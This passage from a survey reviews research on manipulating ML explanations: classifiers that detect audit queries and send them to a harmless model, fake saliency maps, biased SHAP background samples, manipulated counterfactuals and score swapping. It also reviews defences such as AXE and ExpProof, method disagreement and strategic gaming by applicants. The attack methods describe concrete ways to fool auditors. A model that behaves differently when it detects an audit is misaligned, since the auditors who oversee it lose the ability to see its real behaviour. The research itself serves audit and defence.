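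The paper's introduction overstates these results by claiming that the explanations did not flag the sensitive feature as important for any test record. With two decoys, SHAP still ranked race first for about a third of defendants. Because SHAP values must add up exactly, SHAP attributes the prediction to several features, including race, when no single decoy accounts for it.

Changing LIME's neighbourhood or the number of groups in SHAP's background data did not stop the attack. Using both methods would sometimes stop it, because classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

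These models were an extreme case. They used only race, so they gave every African-American defendant one prediction and everyone else the other, which an auditor could see from the predictions alone. Slack and colleagues did not test a model that combines race with legitimate features, where faked explanations would matter more because a gap between groups could have an innocent cause.

### Detecting a model with two behaviours

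Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for model outputs that are unusual for their inputs. They report that their method detects when a model's decision process is being concealed, and that a related defence reduces the effect of the attack on both LIME and SHAP. Because this approach depends on unusual outputs, it offers no protection against a provider that leaves the model unchanged and manipulates another part of the explanation, such as SHAP's background data.

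In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) propose combining the two explanation methods by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. They first repeated the COMPAS attack and got nearly identical results. They then varied the quality of the attacker's detector, measured by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. LIME stopped identifying race quite suddenly once the detector was good enough, while SHAP got worse gradually, starting with much weaker detectors. The combined method stayed more than 80% accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and then declined gradually.

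This is weak evidence of a defence. The attacks were designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, and Chauhan and colleagues say that a fair test needs an attack designed for the combination. Multiplying the two values also causes problems. If an attack reduces LIME's value for race to zero, the product is zero whatever SHAP's value is. Two negative values give a positive product, so the combined number no longer shows whether a feature counted for or against the person.

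*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) presents AXE, a test that uses real cases instead of altered copies. Suppose an explanation gives income as the main reason for a refusal. AXE finds the real applicants with the most similar incomes and predicts that the model made the same decision for the refused applicant as for most of them. It repeats this for every applicant, using the top features in each person's explanation. The score is the share of the model's decisions that AXE predicts correctly.

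Rawal and colleagues recreated the 2020 attack in ten versions. In all ten, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the sensitive feature than to those that named a decoy. For the LIME attack on German Credit, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68. They also tried two older tests, which alter features and measure how much the model's output changes. One failed in three of the ten versions and the other in seven, because the attack affects these tests the same way it affects LIME and SHAP.

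AXE's perfect record comes from an easy task, in which the models used only one feature and the researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature. AXE also gives high scores to explanations naming any feature that predicts the decisions, whether or not the model uses it. If people's neighbourhoods matched their race 95% of the time, an explanation that named the neighbourhood would score about 0.95 for a model that used only race. If a model relied mostly on income but used race in a few borderline cases, an explanation that left out race could still score highly.

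AXE needs real records that include the sensitive feature, as well as the model's genuine decisions. As Bordt and colleagues argued, an auditor with this data can also test the decisions directly by comparing similar people of different races.

### False saliency maps

A provider can also train an image classifier to produce false saliency maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, continued training three standard classifiers to make their maps match a chosen false pattern while keeping their accuracy. In one version, the pattern was the outer frame of the picture, regardless of where the object was. On 10,000 test photographs, this faked Grad-CAM's maps in 82% to 97% of cases, depending on the classifier, and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

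More specific fakes were less reliable. Heo and colleagues tried to swap the maps for "elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures containing both. They tested three classifiers, and the best method for each worked about 95% of the time on one, about 80% on another and almost never on the third. They also used their approach to hide the importance of race and sex in a model that predicted income from census data.

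Retraining might have changed how the classifiers made their decisions, in which case the new maps could have been accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this for one altered classifier by disturbing pixels. The pixels highlighted in the original map mattered as much to the altered classifier as they had to the original one. The new map was false, because the pixels it highlighted mattered less than randomly chosen ones.

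An auditor could use the same comparison to expose a fake, since it only requires queries. But a provider that expected this check could make the model behave differently on disturbed pictures, as the 2020 attack did with altered records. Adding random noise to the model's weights did not reveal the manipulation. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients, was harder to fake. Its maps looked convincingly wrong only after Heo and colleagues gave up about 10 percentage points of accuracy, counting a prediction as correct if the right class was among the top five.

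An attacker can also change the picture and leave the model alone. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to photographs. The classifier's output stayed almost the same and no classification changed, but the saliency map now matched a target map from another photograph, so that a picture of a dog could get the map for a cat. This worked for six explanation methods, with 100 photographs each. Anyone who handles the picture before the explanation is computed could do this, including the person who submits it.

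Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the problem to sharp bends in the model's output. Suppose a score is the larger of x1 and x2. At (1.00, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), and at (0.99, 1.00) it is (0, 1). The score is 1 both times, but a tiny change in the input moves all the credit from one feature to the other. They propose computing the explanation on a version of the network with its bends rounded off. In this example, rounding makes the gradient about (0.5, 0.5) at both points.

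Smoothing recovered the original maps, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation were much less successful. Smoothing takes one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad usually takes 10 to 50. But the smoothed explanation describes a slightly different function from the one that produced the decision.

### Biased background data

SHAP measures contributions against background data, which the provider may supply in an audit. Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, consider an auditor who knows that a model favours men. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate features that differ between the sexes, such as physical strength in a job that involves lifting. The auditor checks this by using SHAP to divide the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of women and a sample of men.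 It draws the women at random but chooses the men to support its explanation.

Suppose the sex feature contributes −0.75 when the model's scores for women are compared with those for low-income men, and −0.25 when they are compared with those for high-income men. If half the men in the sample have high incomes, the feature's SHAP contribution is −0.5. If 80% do, it shrinks to −0.35, even though every record is real and the model is unchanged.

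Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 people. The attack typically cut the sensitive feature's contribution by about 90% on COMPAS and a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by about half on the Adult census data and Communities and Crime. In one Adult example, gender went from the most negative contribution to the sixth most negative.

The simulated auditor also had the model's outputs for everyone and used statistical tests to compare them with the outputs for the samples. The tests consistently missed the fraud, but the attack was designed around them and used only sampling schemes that they would flag less than 10% of the time. The attack was also designed to hide only one feature at a time, and it works only on the version of SHAP that most software computes.

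The simplest defence is for the auditor to choose the sample. An auditor who already holds a list of everyone's outputs can pick entries at random and ask for the records behind them. The auditor can then run the model on each record to check whether the result matches the listed output, which makes it harder for the company to substitute another person's record.

### Counterfactuals that favour one group

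Auditors can also use counterfactuals to look for discrimination, by comparing how much men's and women's records would have to change for them to be approved. The usual search starts at the applicant's record and changes it step by step towards approval, so it may stop at an approved record that is not the closest one.

In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks so that the changes a search recommended depended on where it started. A search that started from a person's real record recommended large changes for both men and women, but one that started from a slightly altered record found that much smaller changes would lead to approval. In their loan example, the alteration added half a year to a man's age. An auditor who runs the standard search finds that men and women need similar changes. The provider then alters the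 record only when advising men, so they get advice that is easier to follow.

On Communities and Crime, where the favoured group was communities without a black majority, the shift cut the required changes by a factor of 20 under the search method that Wachter and colleagues proposed, and by factors of 2.3 to 4.5 under three others. On German Credit, where the favoured group was men, the shift roughly halved the required changes. The factor of 20 is therefore exceptional, and it came from the simplest search method on data with 99 features. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most.

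Slack and colleagues tested three defences on the Communities and Crime dataset. Starting the search from a randomly shifted record reduced the favoured group's advantage to a factor of 1.2, but lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to 75%. A network with a quarter of the parameters was harder to manipulate, but its accuracy was only 72%. Letting the search change fewer features also worked and hardly affected accuracy, though it would give applicants fewer ways to qualify.

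A search that always found the closest approved point would remove the weakness, because its result would no longer depend on the starting point. But Khouna and colleagues showed that such exact answers also make decision trees easier to copy.

The attack also assumes that the provider knows which search method the auditor will use. That is plausible if regulators publish their tests, but Slack and colleagues did not examine whether a model trained against one method also fools another.

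### Substitute models and reassigned scores

In 2019 Aïvodji and co-authors described fairwashing, which Popoola and Sheppard define as building a proxy model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations. It resembles the bouncer's lie, but a single proxy model has to account for the decisions made about many people.

Suppose the bank secretly requires a higher score from female applicants, most of whom have short credit histories. The rule "refuse anyone with less than five years of credit history" might match 90% of its decisions without mentioning sex. The remaining 10% do not prove that the bank is lying, because any honest simplification of a complicated model also makes some mistakes. An auditor should check who is in that 10%. If most are women whom the rule would approve but the bank refused, the rule is hiding discrimination.

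In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) test a newer attack, which changes a model's outputs after the model has produced them. They rank people by score and repeatedly swap the places of men and women who are close together in the ranking. The list of scores stays the same, but some people now have someone else's score. The attacker needs to know only the scores and each person's sex.

The results are mixed. With a simple model of diabetes risk and the records of 520 Bangladeshi patients, the swaps reduced SHAP's value for gender to almost zero. In some settings, they also nearly eliminated the 47-percentage-point gap between male and female patients' rates of positive predictions. But Khan and Khan show SHAP results only for this dataset and model. On German Credit, the gap was only 6 points before the swaps, which widened it in five of the six settings Khan and Khan tried.

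The effect of the attack also depends on who receives the swapped scores. If the provider uses them for real decisions, the gap between the groups does change, and the harm is that individuals get scores that are not theirs. If only the auditor sees them, comparing them with the decisions people received would expose the fraud. Khan and Khan did not test any defence.

### Proving which model produced an explanation

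Many of these frauds are possible because the provider keeps its model secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, use cryptography to prove that an explanation came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Their system has two parts:

- A commitment is a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes in advance. It reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later find different weights that match it.
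- A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Here the statement is that the bank computed this LIME explanation correctly from the committed weights.

LIME depends on randomly altered copies, so a bank could keep generating new sets until one gave a flattering explanation. ExpProof prevents this by generating the copies from two random numbers, one the bank committed to in advance and one the customer sends with the query. The proof checks only that LIME's line is close enough to the best one, which is easier than repeating the calculation that found it.

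Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three standard sets of census and credit data. With 300 altered copies, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. A version of LIME centred on the nearest decision boundary took almost five minutes. A bank could wait this long when processing loan applications, but the neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. Larger models would need more computation, since the proof has to cover the model's answer for every altered copy.

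The proof would stop the bouncer's lie, because an explanation of an invented model would not match the commitment. It would also stop a bank from using different models for different customers or changing the model after an audit, if everyone checks against the same published commitment.

But the bank could still commit to a classifier like the one in the 2020 attack, which sends real applicants to a discriminatory model and altered copies to a harmless one. LIME would then produce a misleading explanation, and the bank could give a valid proof that it had run LIME correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a proof of how the bank trained the model. That would help if the training procedure was designed to mislead, but a properly trained model can still discriminate if its training data reflect past discrimination.

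The proof reveals nothing beyond the prediction and the explanation, but someone can still use those to copy the model or look for training records. The bank may also choose LIME's settings before it commits to them, so it can pick the ones that generally suit it best.

### How often providers fake explanations

These experiments show that providers can fake explanations, but not how often they do. In each experiment, researchers acted as the provider, usually with public data and models they had trained or altered themselves. Counting the providers caught faking explanations would not give a reliable rate either, because a successful fake looks like an ordinary explanation.

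The more elaborate attacks are probably rare. A provider can often get a similar benefit by choosing the most flattering of several honest explanations, which needs no special model and is easy to defend. Code that sends real applicants' data to one model and an auditor's queries to another would be strong evidence of intent if an investigator or former employee found it. Choosing a convenient background sample for SHAP is easier to pass off as an accident, so it may be the more realistic risk. Measuring how common these practices are would require access to providers' code, training records and audit samples.

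## Benchmark measurements of disagreement between explanations

A provider has more freedom to choose among honest explanations when those explanations differ more. Two explanations of a prediction can differ because they come from different methods, different runs of one method, slightly different inputs, or different models that are equally accurate.

A method's settings can affect an explanation as much as the choice of method does. The refused applicant at (2, 1), whose score is x1 times x2, has Shapley values of (1, 1) when the baseline is (0, 0). With a baseline of (1, 1), the score starts at 1. Moving x1 to 2 raises it by 1 in either order, and x2 already has its baseline value, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). The gradient is (1, 2), which ranks x2 first. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The pair (1, 1) divides the whole score between the features,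 (1, 0) explains why this applicant scores more than someone at (1, 1), and (1, 2) gives the rate at which each feature would raise the score.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first asked 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies what they count as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups, so these figures probably don't describe data scientists in general.

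Almost all the interviewees (24) said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They looked at which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these answers. Suppose method A explains a loan score with contributions of +6 for number of accounts, −4 for income, −3 for debt and +1 for age. Method B gives −5 for accounts, −2 for income, −4 for debt and +1 for age. The table compares the top three features (k = 3) for the first four measures and all four features for the other two. Features are ranked by the size of their contributions, ignoring signs.

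| Measure | Definition | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | 0.8 |
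| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 5/6 |

The same two explanations can therefore score anything from 0 to 1, depending on the measure.

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used the COMPAS and German Credit data, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They increased the number of random samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

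On COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement were somewhat higher than the other measures. But COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would average 0.71 on feature agreement. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and the neural networks produced at least as much disagreement as logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that extra features make agreement harder, but the results did not change drastically in a further test with up to 128 features.

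On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is very strict. If two methods rank the words in the same order, except that one puts the other's eleventh word first, every word has a different position and rank agreement is 0 instead of 1. Krishna and colleagues also propose a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions, which would be 0.83 in this example.

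LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole segments of photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, the correlation was 0.001. Part of this difference probably arises because a photograph has far fewer segments than pixels.

On the COMPAS data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other, even for logistic regression. The gradient and SmoothGrad estimate how fast the output changes with each feature, while the other two multiply such rates by the size of the feature, so much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. Han and colleagues' result that each method fits the model in a different neighbourhood is another reason to expect disagreement.

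### How data scientists choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68% of responses, they said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers selected the examples by how well the two rankings correlated, so 68% is not a rate for ordinary predictions. Their paper also describes the selection inconsistently.

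When participants saw a disagreement, they said in 38% of cases that their choice would depend on the situation. Otherwise they tended to prefer Kernel SHAP. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were based on intuition about which features ought to matter. In a further 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find faults in a model, because an explanation that reveals a strange dependence will look wrong.

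Of the 19 participants who described their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, represents 12 of these 14 people. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result fits the finding of Kaur and co-authors (2020) that data scientists often misunderstood explanation tools and trusted them too much.

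### Repeated runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same prediction. Suppose one run draws only three copies of the loan applicant: (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 1) and (2, 0.5). Their scores are 3.75, 1.5 and 1, and the plane through them has slopes of about (1.17, 2.17). If the next run draws (1.5, 0.5), (2.5, 1) and (2, 1.5), the slopes are about (0.83, 1.83).

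Both runs estimate the same quantity, so the difference between their results is estimation error. Using more copies reduces this error but requires more queries. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, cite evidence that several algorithms for finding counterfactuals also give different results across runs, even with the same model, input and settings.

### Near-identical inputs

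Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation changes when the input barely does. If e(x) is the explanation of input x, they search a small region around x for the x′ that maximises

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

For the gradient of x1 times x2, this ratio is always 1, because the gradient is the input with its two features swapped. For the larger of x1 and x2, the gradient changes from (1, 0) at the point (1.00, 0.99) to (0, 1) at the point (0.99, 1.00), so the ratio for those two points is 100.

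Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier but not for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, small changes to the images significantly affected the explanations from all seven methods they tested, and LIME's most of all. A nearly invisible change to a photograph of a dog moved the predicted probability from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different saliency map.

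These are worst cases that a search found, so they don't show how much explanations vary between typical neighbours. LIME's random sampling may also inflate its ratio. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.01, comparing inputs 0.001 apart gives a ratio of about 10 even if the model is smooth.

Averaging makes explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves that the ratio for SmoothGrad and for C-LIME, the version of LIME with random shifts, is at most G/(2σ), where G is the model's steepest slope and σ is the typical size of the shifts. Doubling the shifts halves this limit, but the explanation then describes a wider area around the applicant. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that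 smoother models also lead to more stable explanations.

Sometimes an explanation should change abruptly between similar inputs. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree that splits at 3, so inputs of 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches and the model may use entirely different features for them. A faithful explanation should show this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that someone debugging a model may want to see such behaviour, but argue that someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the stable patterns. An applicant just below a cutoff also needs to know about the abrupt change.

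### Equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ because the bank could have trained another model that works equally well. Suppose that x2 was exactly half of x1 for every past applicant. Three models then give the same score to all of them, and to the applicant at (2, 1):

| Model | Score at (2, 1) | Gradient | Shapley values from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 times x2 | 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
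| x1² / 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 times x2² | 2 | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |

No accuracy test on such applicants could distinguish the models, but the bank would give a different reason for the refusal with each model, and each reason would be correct for that model. If an applicant raised x2 to 1.5 and changed nothing else, the first and third models would approve the application and the second would refuse it.

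Krishna and colleagues compared methods on one model at a time, so their figures leave out variation between models. This variation would remain even if the methods agreed perfectly. It matters most to people who read an explanation as a fact about the world, such as a doctor who wants to know which symptom predicts a disease. It matters less to an applicant dealing with one bank, who is affected only by the model that bank uses.

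### Why faithfulness metrics don't settle the matter

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common metrics for finding the explanation most faithful to a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score falls after removing the features that the explanation names, and a large fall is better. Sufficiency measures the fall after keeping only those features, and a small fall is better. Infidelity measures how well the attributions predict changes in the model's score when the input is altered.

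Suppose a bank gives 2 points for a guarantor, or 3 points for a good income together with a long credit history, whichever is higher. An applicant who has all three gets 3 points. One explanation of this score names the guarantor and another names income.

| Explanation | Score without the named feature | Score with only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 3 | 2 |
| Income | 2 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks income higher because removing the guarantor doesn't change the score, while sufficiency ranks the guarantor higher because it gives 2 points on its own. Neither result is wrong, since income is necessary for the full score and the guarantor comes closer to being enough by itself.

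Such conflicts also occur in practice. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics for explanations of tabular classifiers and concludes that the choice of metrics leaves users unsure how to proceed. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) studies textual explanations written by language models. On one set of questions, two faithfulness metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

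*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) tries to test the metrics themselves by measuring their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the more faithful of two explanations a better score. Since nobody knows the true reasons for a prediction, the test assumes that real explanations are more faithful than random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best on this test. But a metric that scores real explanations above random ones may still fail to show whether LIME's or SHAP's explanation is more faithful. AXE, which can reward features that the model doesn't use, doesn't avoid this problem either.

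### Synthetic tests with known answers

In a synthetic test, researchers generate the data from a formula, so they know which features matter. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) built three such tasks, each with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the outcome. In one task these features had separate linear effects, in another they had curved effects, and in the third they mostly worked in pairs. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and compared four standard explanation methods with his own new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters out directions in which the model's output varies little across the training data. The table shows each method's average rank correlation with the known answer.

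| Method | Linear | Curved | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME came second on the linear task and last on the other two, so a single benchmark could make it look good or bad. SHAP was more consistent, but its rankings of individual features were still far from the known answer.

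The "known answer" depends on two of Katakam's choices. He defined a feature's true importance as the rate at which the output changes with that feature, multiplied by the feature's value. This favours methods that measure contributions and could penalise a correct plain gradient. He also calculated importance from the formula that generated the data, not from the trained network. On the two harder tasks, the networks had fitted their training data perfectly, including its random errors, and may have used irrelevant features to do so. A method that faithfully reported this would score lower than one that filtered it out.

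On real census and credit-card data, Katakam removed the features each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how fast accuracy fell. The five methods performed almost equally well, and AGOP-IxG came last on the census data. Synthetic tests are therefore useful for finding methods that fail on a known type of model, but they can't show that a method will work for a bank whose model has an unknown structure.

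### Averaging methods and training models to agree

Some researchers average the importance ranks from several methods. Averaging several runs of LIME makes sense because they estimate the same thing, but averaging different methods can produce a number with no clear meaning. For the loan applicant, the average of the gradient (1, 2) and the Shapley values (1, 1) is (1, 1.5). This average understates how fast x2 would raise the score, and its total of 2.5 doesn't match the score of 2. The result also depends on which methods are included, since adding SmoothGrad would pull the average towards the gradient. Reporting only the features that all methods agree on is safer, but it may leave out the reason that matters most to the applicant.

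Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead make agreement between explanation methods part of the model's training, with an adjustable weight. This tends to make the model more linear. That may be worthwhile if the simpler model is accurate enough, but it changes the model's decisions as well as the explanations.

### Splitting the data into regions

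Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, attribute disagreement to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Of the three methods they study, partial dependence counts only a feature's own effect, SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved, and permutation importance assigns the whole interaction to each of them.

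In the loan model with baseline (0, 0), neither feature alone raises the score, but together they raise it by 2. Partial dependence therefore gives (0, 0), SHAP gives (1, 1) and permutation importance gives (2, 2). With baseline (1, 1), x1 alone raises the score by 1, x2 adds nothing, and there is no interaction, so all three methods give (1, 0).

Laberge and colleagues prove that permutation importance, SHAP and partial dependence always agree if the model has no interactions between features. To reduce disagreement in other models, they grow a decision tree that divides the data into regions with weak interactions, then explain each prediction using only records from its own region as the baseline. In a model of bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth and partial dependence gave it no importance. The trees split the data into working and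 non-working days first, because the hour of the day has a different effect on each.

Across six datasets and 60 models, these trees reduced disagreement more than random trees or ordinary decision trees did. Any split into smaller regions shrinks the attributions, which automatically lowers the measured disagreement. But ordinary trees shrank the attributions most and still reduced disagreement less than these trees, so weaker interactions seem to account for the part of the reduction that smaller attributions don't explain.

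This is the most informative remedy because it shows where the model behaves differently. But these three methods can agree without answering the applicant's question. With baseline (1, 1), they all give x2 no credit, although raising x2 to 1.5 would get the loan approved.

Dividing the data into regions can also hide the feature used to define them. If the tree splits applicants by sex, everyone in the women's region has the same value for that feature, so SHAP gives sex a contribution of zero there. Laberge and colleagues recommend publishing the tree alongside the explanations, which would reveal the split. However, users have to understand several regions instead of one ranking.

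### Whether disagreement is a problem

Laberge and colleagues also write that disagreement is "actually expected", since the methods describe models in different ways. On this view, the disagreement does no harm once people know which question each method answers. Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the right faithfulness metric depends on what the explanation is supposed to show and how people will use it.

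This is largely right about disagreement between methods. The split between the gradient methods on COMPAS is alarming only if one expects rates and contributions to match, and a developer who understands both can learn from the difference. But the argument does not justify variation between runs, which give different answers to the same question. Understanding what each method measures is also a lot to expect of users, given that many of Krishna and colleagues' participants chose a method by its reputation.

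Stating the question does not settle who chooses it. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that selects reasons for refusing credit by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. In the loan example, (3, 1) and (2, 1.5) would both be approved. The applicant at (2, 1) falls 1 point short of either profile, but the shortfall is due entirely to x1 in the first comparison and entirely to x2 in the second. By choosing the reference profile, the bank could therefore decide which feature to give as the reason for refusal, even if it stated the profile openly.

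### Choosing the convenient explanation

Goethals and colleagues describe how a provider can exploit this freedom without changing the model or saying anything false. It can switch to another method, adjust the current method's settings, or rerun a randomized method until it likes the result, which may not take many runs. If LIME lists an embarrassing feature in 80% of runs, and the runs are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs leaves it out.

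Goethals and colleagues' main example is a person refused credit in an Australian dataset with 14 features. They list the explanations that eight counterfactual algorithms produced. One changed only the person's other investments, another changed only the bank account, and others changed several features at once. They conclude that switching algorithms can bring any feature into the explanation, but that is true here only because one algorithm changed all 14. The other seven explanations leave out sex, which is encouraging for a bank that wants to avoid mentioning it.

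A company could also choose between explanations for reasons other than hiding discrimination. A lender could give practical advice to customers it wants and near-impossible advice to others, such as doubling their income, even if the model treats both groups alike. An employer could tell rejected applicants that they needed a programming skill and show them an advertisement for a course. A carmaker could pick the explanation of a crash that blames the driver. These scenarios are hypothetical, and Goethals and colleagues don't show that any company has done this. But such choices would be hard to detect, because every explanation would pass a check against the real model.

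Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on which explanation method to use in which situation, with independent auditors to check compliance. Until then, they would require providers to disclose their method and settings. If the bank had to commit to these before seeing any applications, it could no longer pick an explanation for each applicant, and a fixed random seed would stop it from rerunning LIME to get a different explanation. It could still choose the settings that generally make its model look best, unless someone else chose them.

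## Models and a field experiment on applicants who game disclosed rules

Providers often argue that they must keep their models secret because people who know how a model works will game it. Governments and companies have made this argument about tax audits, credit scoring and life insurance, according to NYU Law's *Inner Workings*. In this case, the people who use explanations are ordinary applicants who want a better decision.

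### Gaming and improvement

Applicants game a model when they change a feature without changing what it stands for. For example, if a lender treats frequent phone calls as a sign of steady income, someone who makes twenty extra calls to a friend gets a higher score but is no more likely to repay.

Applicants improve when a change they make to meet a disclosed rule also makes them a better risk. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2020) gives the example of a bank that tells a customer she would get a loan if she cut her credit card debt by 20%. Cutting the debt would reduce the interest she pays and leave her more money to repay the loan.

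The same change in a bank's records can reflect either gaming or a real improvement in the customer's finances. If a customer pays off her credit card with money borrowed from a relative, her card debt falls but she owes as much as before. To tell the two apart, the bank has to know what causes people to repay, but most models learn only what predicts repayment.

### The game between provider and applicants

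Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. The provider first announces a rule. Each applicant then decides whether the benefit of changing a feature is worth the effort or expense. A provider that anticipates this chooses the rule that will work best after applicants have responded.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, use a simple version. An applicant whose natural behaviour is x₀ can change it to x at a cost of ½c(x − x₀)², and receives α + βx from the provider. Each extra unit brings in β, while the cost of the next unit is c(x − x₀) and keeps rising. The applicant therefore stops at

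x = x₀ + β/c

Suppose a lender sets credit limits based on the number of calls people make, and the right limit for each person equals their natural number of calls. Applicants A and B cannot change how many calls they make, while C and D can do so easily (c = 1/4). If the lender gives calls a weight of β = 1, C and D each make 4 extra calls. If it halves the weight, they each make 2. In both cases the lender sets α so that the average limit is right.

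| Applicant | Right limit | Calls at weight 1 | Limit | Calls at weight ½ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 |

At a weight of 1, B and C look identical to the lender, although B deserves a limit three times as high as C's. Halving the weight cuts the average squared error from 4 to 1.25. If nobody gamed the rule, halving the weight would be a bad choice, because a weight of 1 would give everyone exactly the right limit.

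The errors arise because some applicants can game the rule more easily than others. If all four could change their calls as easily as C and D, each would make 4 extra calls, and the lender could subtract 4 from everyone's count and set every limit correctly. The applicants would still be worse off, since each would have spent 2 on pointless calls.

Many companies instead keep the rule secret and retrain the model when behaviour shifts. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, retraining alternated between two bad rules, both with average squared errors above 1,000, while a rule that anticipated the change in behaviour had an error of about 7. They chose the settings to show how much damage gaming can do. In simulations based on their Kenyan data, retraining caught up after about four rounds but then got worse again.

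### Counterfactuals that applicants will act on

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez apply the same reasoning to counterfactual explanations. The bank gives each refused applicant one counterfactual, and the applicant acts on it if approval is worth at least as much as the change costs. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the applicant, and the bank breaks even on borrowers who have an 80% chance of repaying. It could give any of three pieces of advice:

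| Cut card debt by | Cost to the applicant | Chance of repaying afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 82% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 90% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 97% |

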